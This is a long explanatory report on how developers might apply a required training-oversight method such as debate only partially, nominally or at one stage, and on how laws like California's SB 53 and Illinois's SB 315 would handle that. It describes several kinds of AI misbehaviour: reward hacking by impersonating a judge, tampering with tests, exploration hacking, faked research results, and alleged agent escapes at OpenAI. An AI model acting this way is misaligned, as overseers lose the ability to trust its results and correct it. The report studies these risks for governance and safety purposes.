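# Nominal, Partial and Stage-Limited Use of a Required AI Oversight Method

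## What a required oversight method is, and three ways to apply it without effect

A required oversight method is a way of supervising an AI model during training that a law, a contract or a company's own published safety framework obliges the developer to use. The supervision comes from an overseer (a person, another AI model or some combination of them) whose judgements provide the training signal. A developer can use a method that fits the rule's description and still produce much the same model as it would have without it. How this can happen depends on how developers train models and where in the process the overseer is involved.

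### The stages of training

Developers build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, can do almost nothing with it on command. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on chosen examples so that it learns to give answers in the right form.

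Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt and its score, or reward, make up an episode. The score may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer, from people who say which of two answers they prefer, or from a second AI model acting as judge. Developers usually alternate between training and testing, and they often keep fine-tuning the model after release to fix problems or update it. So "the training" in a rule may refer to several separate runs with different sources of reward.

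Whatever supplies the reward strongly influences the model, including through its mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the only judge. They kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to see when the judge was wrong. The reward kept climbing, but the share of correct answers rose and then fell. Among other tricks, the model had learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, and it did this in about 90% of attempts by the time the run was 30% complete. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the model finds what earns reward, even though that may have little to do with what the developer wanted.

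### What oversight methods are for

People can catch such tricks only in work they are able to check. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback in training when human judges have limited skill and time. Limited skill matters most once models surpass their human judges, but limited time is already a problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), which nobody can grade at the speed training needs.

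Researchers have proposed several ways around this, and a rule might require any of them. In debate, one AI model (the solver) answers a question, a second (the critic) attacks the answer, and a judge who may be weaker than either decides who wins. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the judge votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gains by finding faults that the judge would have missed.

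In AI feedback guided by written principles, the developer writes down how the model should behave, and an AI model grades answers against that text. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, with showing that written principles can partly replace continuous human judgement.

Recursive reward modelling starts from a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that developers use reward models to give feedback to other models, and that successively more capable reward models help to train increasingly powerful systems. The hope is that the whole chain stays grounded in human judgement.

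Step-by-step supervision, also known as process supervision, scores each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. These steps are often in the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. In mathematics, this method has worked better than scoring only the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that open-ended agent work often lacks steps with a checkable answer, and says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step supervision for agents in real use.

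### Partial, nominal and stage-limited application

Northmoor, an invented developer, promises in its safety framework to train its next model with debate. It plans a reinforcement learning run of ten million episodes, and it could keep the promise in three ways that take little effort.

The developer could use debate on 2% of the prompts and let an ordinary AI judge score the rest. This is partial application, in which the developer runs the method on only some of the training it was meant to cover. Coverage, the share of training that the method reached, is here 2% of episodes, or 200,000 debates. Even that many debates can be too few to discourage cheating. Suppose the model finds a trick that always fools the ordinary judge and always fails in a debate. The trick earns an average reward of 0.98, while honest work that succeeds seven times in ten earns 0.70. Debate would have to cover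 more than 30% of episodes before honest work earned more than the trick. This toy calculation assumes that the model cannot tell in advance which episodes will end in a debate.

Northmoor could instead debate every prompt, bringing coverage to 100%, but appoint a tiny model as judge. This is nominal application, where the developer runs the method with settings or an overseer so weak that it hardly affects the model. It reduces strength, meaning how reliably the overseer catches what it should and how much its verdict changes the reward. Some evidence supports the worry about small judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of debater and judge on coding and logic problems, and measured how well the judge sorted right answers from wrong ones. Adding a critic improved three pairings by between 7 and 16 points. It didn't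 improve the pairing with the smallest judge, a model of four billion parameters, but it also didn't improve one with a judge five times that size, so smallness can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also involved no training. Northmoor could also make the method nominal with an excellent judge, by letting its verdict count for only one hundredth of the reward.

As a last option, Northmoor could run the debates properly for three weeks, on every prompt and with a capable judge, and then train the model for four months with ordinary reinforcement learning and no critic. This is stage-limited application, in which the developer uses the method at one stage and later stages change the model without it. Later training can weaken what earlier training instilled. In every set-up that Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team tried, a single model trained directly on an AI judge's rewards learned to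 fool the judge. Northmoor's four months are the same kind of training if an AI judge supplies the reward. In the safety argument that Buhl and colleagues sketch for debate, the developer continues the debate training even while the model is in use.

All three Northmoors could truthfully say "We trained with debate." So could a fourth that combined their shortcuts, debating only a tenth of its prompts, with a poor judge, and only in the first month. Someone using the finished model could not easily detect any of this. In the set-up that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe, the critic is used only to produce the training signal, and at deployment the developer keeps only the solver's first answer.

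Public descriptions of training, at today's usual level of detail, would not settle the matter either. In the summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) writes that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each underwent "substantial post-training" aimed at producing a helpful assistant whose behaviour fits the company's published constitution, but it does not state how much of any method was used. The training description in its system card for the earlier Claude Opus 5 uses the word "rigorous" and also gives no amounts. None of this suggests that Anthropic skimps, but a developer that did could publish the same sentences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers generally know little about how developers train and safeguard most advanced models, partly because companies have real trade secrets to protect.

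A shortfall is the gap between how a rule required a method to be applied and how it was applied. If Northmoor promised only "debate" in its framework, it can argue that legally there is no shortfall, because it didn't specify how much debate it would use.

### Fraud, error and economy

False records are a different problem. If Northmoor had debated 2% of its prompts and reported 60%, it would have lied, and an inspector could have caught the lie by comparing the report with the run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes tools for this. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, and a verifier re-runs part of the declared work to check the registry. These tools do not detect weak oversight that is accurately recorded. A verifier who re-ran a sample of Northmoor's debates with the same tiny judge would only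 confirm that the debates took place as declared.

Honest mistakes are harder to distinguish, because they can leave the model in the same state. Some are errors in execution, such as a software fault that makes half the prompts skip the critic, so that the run no longer matches the developer's own plan. Others are errors in the plan. In early runs, Kenton and colleagues set no word limit on the critic. Its attacks grew longer, the judge was biased towards long answers, and the critic soon won on almost every prompt whether or not the solver was right. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this. A developer unaware of the problem could make the same error in good faith and end up with an overseer that was close to useless. The run's records can show whether the method's application was partial, nominal or stage-limited. To judge whether the cause was a mistake or a decision, an inspector also needs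 evidence of what the developer's own tests had found and what the developer did next.

A small amount of oversight can also be legitimate when it is enough to do the job. Oversight costs money, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats when and how much of it to apply as a design question. The classic example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which software agents learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots while people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. That is a smaller share than Northmoor's 2%, but the feedback also affected how the agents were trained on the rest. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and that model scored everything the agent did. People also kept making new comparisons as the agent changed, which kept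 it from exploiting flaws in the reward model. At Northmoor, the ordinary judge learns nothing from the debates, so they have no effect on the other 98% of episodes.

Dropping the rebuttal, the turn in which the solver answers the critic, can be harmless in one run and damaging in another. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computing. Kenton and colleagues likewise saw no advantage from a rebuttal with their standard judge. But when they weakened the judge by switching off its chain of thought and holding its replies under fifty words, the rebuttal helped keep the judge reliable during training and improved the solver's accuracy. A rule that always required rebuttals would therefore waste money at some developers, but making them optional would let others drop them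 where they help.

Tasks with an answer key raise a similar issue. Kenton and colleagues' model reached 77.3% accuracy when a program checked its answers, compared with 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the judge alone. They say that where such answer labels exist, one would simply use them. A developer therefore has a good case for skipping debate on arithmetic. The case is weaker for coding, even though a program can also check the work, because an agent may tamper with the tests to pass them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hope a critic would expose that sort of conduct.

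### Why developers are tempted

Debate adds work to training, and its benefits are easy to miss. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training with debate took more steps to reach peak accuracy, because they had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two players stable and because only half of each batch trained the solver. Debate also complicated the code and made the training harder to run. It raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues think the more important gain is that accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas it declined in the ordinary run, but they could see this only because they had the correct answers. A developer without an answer key would have to rely on the reward curve, and in these runs the reward rose further without debate, so cutting the debates to save money would look like an improvement.

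Competition adds to the pressure, because a firm that delays a release for more safety work may lose customers to a less careful one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a study in which people in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A developer that is falling behind and suspects its competitors of reducing their own oversight is in roughly that position, though a game differs greatly from decisions in a real company.

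*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which competition among firms that build products on an AI model generally raises the provider's spending on safety. These firms bear costs when the AI model is unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. This is plausible for failures that customers notice and pay for. It is less convincing for harm to third parties, or for the strength of a judge in a training run, which no customer can inspect. In the same economic model, auditing and fines also raise safety investment, though they reduce profits somewhat and may slow adoption. An auditor could fine Northmoor, however, only if the company's promise specified how much debate it would use, with what judge, and until when.

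## What existing rules oblige a developer to do

As of December 2026, none of the main frontier AI laws in the United States and the European Union requires developers to use a specific oversight method in training. A company could leave debate, step-by-step supervision and every similar method out of its next training run without breaking any of these laws. But the laws can turn a promise the company chose to publish into a legal duty.

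### Four laws and no named method

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), it requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about whether they have complied. Each company chooses its own measures for preventing catastrophic risks and explains them in the framework. The law defines these risks as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

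Illinois passed SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's briefing for clients, describes it as modelled in large part on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. The RAISE Act is also due to take effect in January 2027, so only California's law is in force for now. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) characterises all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which helps explain why none of them mentions a training method.

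The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, and assess and mitigate that risk. They must also document the training process, including its techniques and what they designed the model to optimise for. An official could therefore learn from the file that a company had used debate, but the Act doesn't oblige the company to use it. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show compliance, calls for a written safety framework and lists examples of suitable mitigations, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. That is a training measure, but it is optional and the Code doesn't specify how much fine-tuning to do. Article 14 of the Act, headed "Human oversight", concerns people who supervise high-risk systems in use, so it doesn't require an oversight method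 during training.

### How a promise becomes a duty

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) shows most clearly how a developer can become bound to use a method it chose to name. Under the engrossed text (the version with the first chamber's amendments written in), a large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including mitigations for catastrophic risk, internal governance, and the danger that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. Suppose Northmoor writes under mitigations, "We train our models with debate." The bill doesn't require that statement, but once Northmoor has made it, failing to train with debate is a failure to comply with the framework, and misdescribing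 what it did is a separate violation.

This route has obvious weaknesses. A company worried about liability can leave the method out, or describe it more vaguely than it otherwise would. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Where a company makes its promise also matters, because the Illinois Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. A sentence about debate in a blog post, or in a paper on mathematical reasoning, probably falls outside that definition.

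An Illinois developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material modification. Northmoor could drop debate in the fourth week of a run and publish the change in the eighth. Legislators didn't specify which version an auditor should apply when the framework changes during a run.

The public will see at most a summary. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, the Illinois Act requires a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the "other steps taken" to fulfil the framework. A system card, which companies already publish with a new model, can serve as the report. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were prone to destroying data when they ran into a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user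 make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It then built a test of whether this had worked. The card describes this oversight in training clearly, but OpenAI did not state what share of episodes included the simulated user, or how much weight that reward had relative to the reward for finishing the task.

### What an Illinois auditor would have to decide

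A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job. That phrase does not exclude training logs, reward settings or the identity of the judge model, and an auditor could reasonably insist that nobody can check a promise about debate without them. The developer can require the auditor to read the materials on site and can restrict notes and copies. Even so, the auditor gets much better access than outsiders have now.

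Even with the logs, the auditor will have difficulty judging compliance because the Act does not define the standard. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's framework section, which includes the developer's duty to follow its own framework, but that phrase is not among the fifteen terms the Act defines.

If Northmoor debated only 2% of its prompts, its lawyers would point to 200,000 debates and call that substantial. An auditor might answer that 98% of the training went ahead without the method. The Act doesn't set a minimum coverage or specify the unit for counting it, and coverage in episodes can differ a lot from coverage in computing power. If Northmoor instead used the tiny judge, the auditor may not need to decide whether it "substantially" complied, because when a framework promises debate without describing the judge, Northmoor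 complies in full even if the judge is hopeless.

The Northmoor that trained with debate for three weeks and then without a critic for four months can also argue that it kept its promise, since it did train with debate. Under the Act, a model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The four months therefore count towards whether the law covers the model, but no similar clause extends a promised mitigation to those months.

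The auditor must also describe any "material deviations" from the requirements, explain them and give the developer's rationale. In ordinary legal and accounting use, a deviation is material if it is large enough to matter to somebody who relies on the statement. The Act does not specify who that somebody is or how to measure materiality. Measuring it by the gap in percentage points between promised and actual coverage can mislead. In the toy calculation for Northmoor, honest work beat the judge-fooling trick only above 30% coverage, so a fall from a promised 60% to 40% would leave honest work ahead, while a fall half as large, from 35% to 25%, would put the trick ahead.

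A more basic problem with strength and stage is that an auditor needs a baseline to identify a deviation. If Northmoor swapped its judge for a cheaper one halfway through the run, that is a deviation only if the framework described the first judge. Likewise, ending the debates early is a deviation only if the framework gave an end date.

A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The penalty clause does not include the words "substantially" or "material", so on its face the Attorney General, who alone can sue, could pursue a gap that the auditor thought too small to report. For the smallest company the duty covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. It is unclear whether a shortfall running through ten million episodes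 counts as one violation or many.

The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, but exempts a statement that was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". A Northmoor executive who announces "We trained with debate", relying on a competent team's account, probably meets both conditions, even with coverage of 2%. If the team's own tests had shown that the judge accepted almost anything, a claim that debate had kept the model honest might be sincere but unreasonable. The Act doesn't specify what a company should have tested before making such a claim.

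An announcement can also be true when it is made and become misleading later. At the end of the third week, every episode had included a debate, so Northmoor could truthfully announce that it was debating every prompt. After four more months of ordinary training, the same announcement would mislead anyone who read it, but the Act does not expressly require Northmoor to correct it.

The exception protects only statements, though, and does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. A company that sincerely believed 2% was enough could still owe a penalty for falling short, if the framework's wording supports finding that it did.

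Two gaps make the auditor's work harder. First, audits are annual, so a training run may have ended many months before the auditor arrives, and the Act requires developers to keep the audit report and any information they redacted, but not training logs. Second, the Act's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. These may not include the engineer who set debate to 2%, who would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

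### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's version of the duty met its first public challenge within six weeks of taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI called this a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so the company could not rule out that it had reached the High level.

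According to Nolan, the framework calls for special safeguards for models with this classification, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke this promise, saying that the company did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before deployment.

OpenAI denied any violation and said it was "confident in our compliance". It had already explained in the system card that, on its reading, the safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI saw no evidence that the model had such autonomy. It also conceded that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High-cybersecurity model needed the safeguards, regardless of the model's autonomy. It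 promised to clarify the wording in later versions.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. It also disputed OpenAI's claim that the model lacked autonomy, arguing that OpenAI could not prove this when an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

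A framework that the law obliges a company to follow has to be clear to people who didn't help write it. OpenAI may well have meant what it says it meant, but it published this clarification alongside the model it used the clarification to excuse. The defence also depends on a capability that OpenAI could measure only indirectly.

OpenAI had been monitoring its models' internal use for five months, but only after the fact. In the system card, it also acknowledged that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which it would argue that its safeguards suffice. If the Midas Project's reading is right, this monitoring did not fill the gap.

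That dispute was only about whether OpenAI owed the safeguards at all. A promise to train with debate gives the parties far more to disagree about, and the outcome would also matter outside California. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. Because Illinois borrowed so much of SB 53, a California ruling on what it means to comply with a framework would be an obvious source of guidance for an Illinois court.

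### California's complaint against OpenAI

The state did sue in November 2026, over a different matter. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models over about two and a half days. The claims that follow are the state's allegations, made on "information and belief", and no court has ruled on them.

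The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and secure environments for testing. He calls these assurances misleading, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while experimenting with and training models. If that is true, OpenAI told the public about protection at one stage and worked without it at another, much as in stage-limited application. However, the safeguards in question are containment, monitoring and limits on dangerous behaviour. The state does not accuse OpenAI here of skimping on a method that supplies the training signal.

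OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

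The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance statutes and does not mention SB 53, although unfair competition claims can be based on violations of other laws, so SB 53 could still be relevant. A company's assurances may therefore have legal consequences even when they are not part of its formal framework. Proving them misleading still requires knowing what happened, and the Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An auditor with a right to read the unredacted messages would have better evidence than the state says it has.

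### Bills in Congress and the White House deadline

Three federal proposals would go further than the state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a regime for evaluating advanced models, and a power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues mention no required training method in any of the three, so the proposals matter here for what each would let an outsider check.

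The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists six sponsors from both parties and a referral to House committees on 23 July 2026. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), contains two kinds of inspection. The first is an annual audit of whether a large developer complied with its own framework, and it would have the same problem as the Illinois audit.

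The second applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A licensed verification organisation would judge whether the company's framework and mitigations are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could catch nominal application, because the verifier could find that Northmoor had kept its promise but that the promise was too weak. The verifier would have a reason to look closely, because it could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to act on its advice. It would also have to tell the regulator in advance which metrics and methods it planned to use.

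The July text also directed a Commerce official to set minimum requirements for frameworks. These could have required a company to state how much of a method it would use. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards, though it keeps the independent verifiers.

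Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Act also relies on independent verifiers. Unlike an annual auditor, a licensing body can withhold approval until the developer produces its training records. Whether it would ask for them depends on the standard it applies. Approval at release also leaves open what happens when the developer modifies the model afterwards.

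Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. If the final text allows it, these evaluators could also ask to see the training run.

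The draft would also let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Of these proposals, this comes closest to a numerical oversight duty. Hashim and colleagues read it as a power to ban fully automated AI research, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of people supervising research, not the feedback a model receives in training. Applying the clause to training would be difficult because of the word "human". A developer that used an AI model as judge could debate every prompt to a high standard and still record no human oversight of those episodes. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

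The White House has set a much shorter timetable. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. How much this helps training oversight depends on what the companies hire the auditors to do. Auditors would need the training logs to check compliance with a framework that promises debate, but not to test finished models for dangerous abilities.

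## Working out what the method must achieve before setting any number

Suppose Northmoor had promised in its framework to use debate on 60% of its prompts. An auditor could check that, but nobody could tell from the figure alone whether 60% was more than enough or useless. To judge it, someone has to explain why debate makes a model safer, list what must be true of the training for that explanation to hold, and ask whether 60% is enough to keep those conditions true. The drafter has to do this before picking the percentage, because otherwise the figure is a guess.

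The usual form for such an explanation is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case's conclusion must concern an outcome, so a developer must do more than show that it followed a standard or ran the best available tests. "We trained with debate" describes a process, so it can only be a step in the argument. Safety engineers in other fields also have to connect their measurements to their arguments. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes a framework that ties measurements of safety performance to the core parts of a safety case.

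### The four claims behind debate

Much of the groundwork exists for debate. The 2025 sketch by Buhl and colleagues describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a model to do AI research, where the danger is that the model sabotages the work, for example by faking results. The model runs for perhaps twelve hours in a data centre with no outside connection, on a job that would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. A copy of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The company then resets the data centre.

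The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ (epsilon prime) of cases.
3. While the model is in use, its error rate does not drift above a slightly larger fraction, ε, because the training continues.
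4. In this setting, a model that errs in a fraction ε of cases cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* recommends breaking such an argument into assumptions precise enough to state as theory or test in clean evaluations. A drafter can use the same breakdown to decide what an inspector should measure.

### Whether training has reached an equilibrium

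For the first claim, Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for diminishing returns, the point where further training barely improves the debaters. The win rate alone won't show this, because it stays the same if both players improve at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore staged matches between versions of the model saved at different points in the run. Against a fixed critic, later solvers kept winning more often until about 40% of the way through the run. The critic seemed to stop improving at about 25%. A developer that ended such a run at 20% would have stopped while both players were still improving, however good its judge was. An inspector could ask for the same test if the developer had kept the saved versions.

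Learning can also level off at a wrong answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one yes-or-no question. The solver picks an answer and one of two supporting arguments, without knowing which argument is which. One argument leads the judge to the truth whatever the critic replies, while the other leads the judge to whichever answer the critic names. The solver changes its choice only when it loses. If the critic always names the opposite answer, the solver soon settles on the truth. If the critic simply agrees with the solver, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the solver settles on the wrong answer and wins every round from then on, which would make the reward curve flat and close to perfect.

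In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried critics that did not learn during the run and found that they did no better than having no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. A rule that requires "a critic" without this condition permits nominal application.

Another danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that the model isn't passing up high rewards this way, and they don't yet know how to get it. One of their ideas is to hold the solver fixed and train the critic further. If the solver's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. A result from Kenton and colleagues is mildly reassuring. When they instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and accuracy rose to about its usual peak.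 But an instruction in a prompt is much easier to train away than a learned disposition, and they leave testing the latter to future work. For now, an inspector can check whether learning has levelled off, but can't reliably check that it levelled off at the best strategy.

### How wrong the judge can be

The second claim concerns the rules of the game and the quality of the judge. Debate is meant for questions whose true answers nobody knows yet, so Buhl and colleagues can't check the model's answers against the truth. They instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each branch. M would take far too much work to run. A real debate follows a single branch, but between strong players that branch is informative, much as one game of Go is some evidence of who is the better player. The claim holds if debate gives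 nearly the same results as M and M is nearly always right.

Debate and M can diverge because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. In a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the safety case, described how these arguments first appeared. In experiments where people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible but muddled argument. The opponent might suspect a flaw but could not point to it.

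*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol to deal with this. A prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has made a confusing argument that it doesn't understand itself, it can't do this reliably, and the estimator wins. The protocol also rejects some correct arguments, those whose conclusion would flip if the probabilities changed slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say these arguments lack stability, and that without it the protocol is less useful but no less safe. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how an earlier version defined stability, so a rule based on the earlier theorem would have relied on a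 faulty proof.

Whether M is right depends heavily on the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training but worry about systematic ones, such as favouring arguments that appeal to human biases. They propose measuring how often the judge errs in trial debates on questions with known answers, for example in mathematics. They admit that the result may not carry over to other subjects, and that nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough.

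Lechner and colleagues prove that a judge who is wrong 1% of the time can produce a model that is wrong substantially more often. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, its error rate can fall to roughly the rate of bad feedback. In debate, the learner sees only verdicts, and for some problems *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*, where *d* is the number of mistakes the best learner could be forced into with a perfect judge. Random errors don't always cancel out either. In another of their examples, the wrong verdicts fall at random, and every learner still makes on average at least three mistakes for every two wrong verdicts.

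Lechner and colleagues chose these problems to show how bad things can get, and their learners are not neural networks, so a drafter can't take a value for ε′ from the results. But the results do show that a drafter shouldn't write the judge's error rate into the rule as if it were the model's.

It also matters when the inspector measures the judge, because a test before training begins would not show how the judge deteriorates as the solver learns to exploit it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength becomes a bad Go player, because it learns moves that work only against that opponent. In Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the solver learned to exploit the judge. Their results also suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter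 more than how good it was at the start.

Even if a model met the second claim perfectly, that would only ensure its answers were correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater can still disclose information in the transcript that it should have withheld.

### Low stakes, and what retraining can repair

The third claim is needed because a model may meet unfamiliar tasks in use, or may have behaved well only during training. Buhl and colleagues address this by continuing to train the model while it is in use. Every action goes to a debate, and the company retrains the model on the results every few steps. An inspector can measure the share of actions debated and the time between updates. Buhl and colleagues would also want evidence that updates reach every running copy.

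Retraining repairs a fault only after the model has acted on it, so the setting has to be low-stakes, meaning that a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Buhl and colleagues make this precise with three quantities:

- ρ (rho) is the most that any single decision can cost.
- *k* is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions.
- *T* is the total number of decisions.

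A setting is low-stakes if ρ × *k*, the most the model can destroy before it is corrected, is small compared with everything at stake. Regret is the total loss relative to what a perfectly aligned system would have achieved. With a perfect training objective, regret over *T* decisions could be kept to the order of ρ*k*√*T*, so the average loss per decision would shrink as *T* grows. For an imperfect objective, Buhl and colleagues add a second term, giving ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*. The second term grows in direct proportion to *T*.

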